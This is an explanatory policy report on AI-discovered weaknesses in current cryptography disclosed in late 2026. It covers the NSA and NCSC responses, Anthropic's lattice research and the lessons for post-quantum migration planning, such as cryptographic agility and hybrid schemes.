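On December 2, 2026, the NSA told owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to new cryptography. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates.

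*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse told journalists the discovery was new and valid, and affected algorithms in current use. This is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but it isn't fully independent, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner.

All of them agree that the public faces no immediate threat. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and thought it would remain a matter for national security. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics.

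Outsiders have only hints about which algorithms are weak. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which banks use widely. Both could be right, because Prince was offering a safe assumption for planning and an algorithm can be weaker without being broken.

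A codebreaking discovery can be urgent even if it does no immediate harm. Suppose a supercomputer would need 100 million years to break a code. A discovery that makes the job a million times easier would cut that to 100 years, so nobody's messages would be in danger yet. A second discovery of the same size would cut it to less than an hour.

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Both companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. If China's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months in AI also applies to this kind of mathematics, a Chinese laboratory could make similar discoveries during 2027. It could do so sooner by stealing one of the unreleased models, which is a further reason to protect model weights.

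The organisations that know about the discovery have reacted differently. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The NSA asked for immediate acceleration. NCSC also called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that those dates "aren't optional". The companies know the most about the weaknesses and chose the earliest date even though hurrying is expensive, which makes their choice notable. But their systems are modern and quick to update, and their models are unusually attractive to spies, so their date isn't necessarily right for a navy.

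R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) observes that the NSA's list of urgent steps begins with an inventory of the cryptography in use. Civilian agencies were supposed to send the White House a prioritised inventory by May 2023. If owners of the most sensitive networks still have to make one in December 2026, the early part of the migration has gone slowly.

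### A second result, about the new standards

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The research describes a theoretical attack by a quantum computer and does not break either standard in practice. But Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run, Otto reported.

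Otto's article, written before the British and company statements, presents the NSA's warning as a response to this research. Whitehouse later said the two were unrelated and "not in the same ballpark". Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that, in the NCSC's view, the lattice research does not threaten the new standards and organisations should keep to their timetables.

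That advice is sensible, since the old algorithms now have a known weakness and also face a threat from quantum computers. But the lattice results suggest this migration may not be the last. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organisations to keep pace with cryptography that is developing faster than they are used to. Agility means being able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. To make this possible, the NSA wants buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that doesn't use lattices, but an organisation can switch to it only if its equipment has enough memory and processing power.

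Organisations can also use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. This takes more computing and makes systems more complicated, but it protects against an unexpected weakness in either method.

### When preparing for one threat helps with another

Planners spent years preparing for quantum computers, but AI found weaknesses in current cryptography first. The Los Alamos researchers had used codebreaking as an example of what AI might do in 2025, so the danger was partly foreseen, but the deadlines and budgets were based on quantum computers. Most of the preparation was still useful.

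| Preparation for quantum computers | Does it help if AI finds a weakness? |
|---|---|
| Listing where each algorithm is in use | Yes, whichever algorithm fails |
| Buying equipment that can accept new algorithms | Yes, even if the new standards fail |
| Moving to NIST's new standards | Yes, if only the old algorithms are weak |
| Tracking the size of foreign quantum computers | No |
| Waiting for a quantum computer to break a small code before paying | No, because the warning would never come |

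The first three help regardless of the cause of failure, because they deal with the part that could fail. The last two concern only one cause. This difference can guide other spending. For example, a shielded wall stops one form of eavesdropping but does nothing about a dishonest employee.

The benefit came partly from good design and partly from luck. The June order defines post-quantum cryptography as resistant to both ordinary and quantum computers, and cryptographers had chosen the new standards with both in mind. But if AI had found a serious weakness in the lattice-based algorithms before it found one in the older ones, the organisations that switched earliest would have been the worst off, unless they had kept the old method running alongside the new.

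Planners should also allow for causes they haven't thought of when they estimate z. If they put the chance of a quantum computer breaking today's codes by 2035 at 20%, and there is an independent 10% chance that somebody finds another way, the total is 28%. Whitehouse made a similar point about people who had delayed because quantum computers "may never turn up". Those people might be right about quantum computers and still lose their secrets if somebody breaks the codes another way.

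The same reasoning can be used to justify any security project, since almost all of them would help against some imaginable danger. Officials can guard against this by asking a project's supporters to name the part that would fail, at least two different ways it could fail, and what the project would do in each case. Replacing old public-key cryptography passes this test easily. If supporters can name only one way, they should have to justify the project's whole cost by the probability of that one failure.

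Even well-chosen preparations have to be ready in time. The discoveries of 2026 posed no immediate threat, and the companies that made them told the government first. If a hostile intelligence service had found a practical attack that autumn, it could have started reading recorded messages four years before the first big American deadline.
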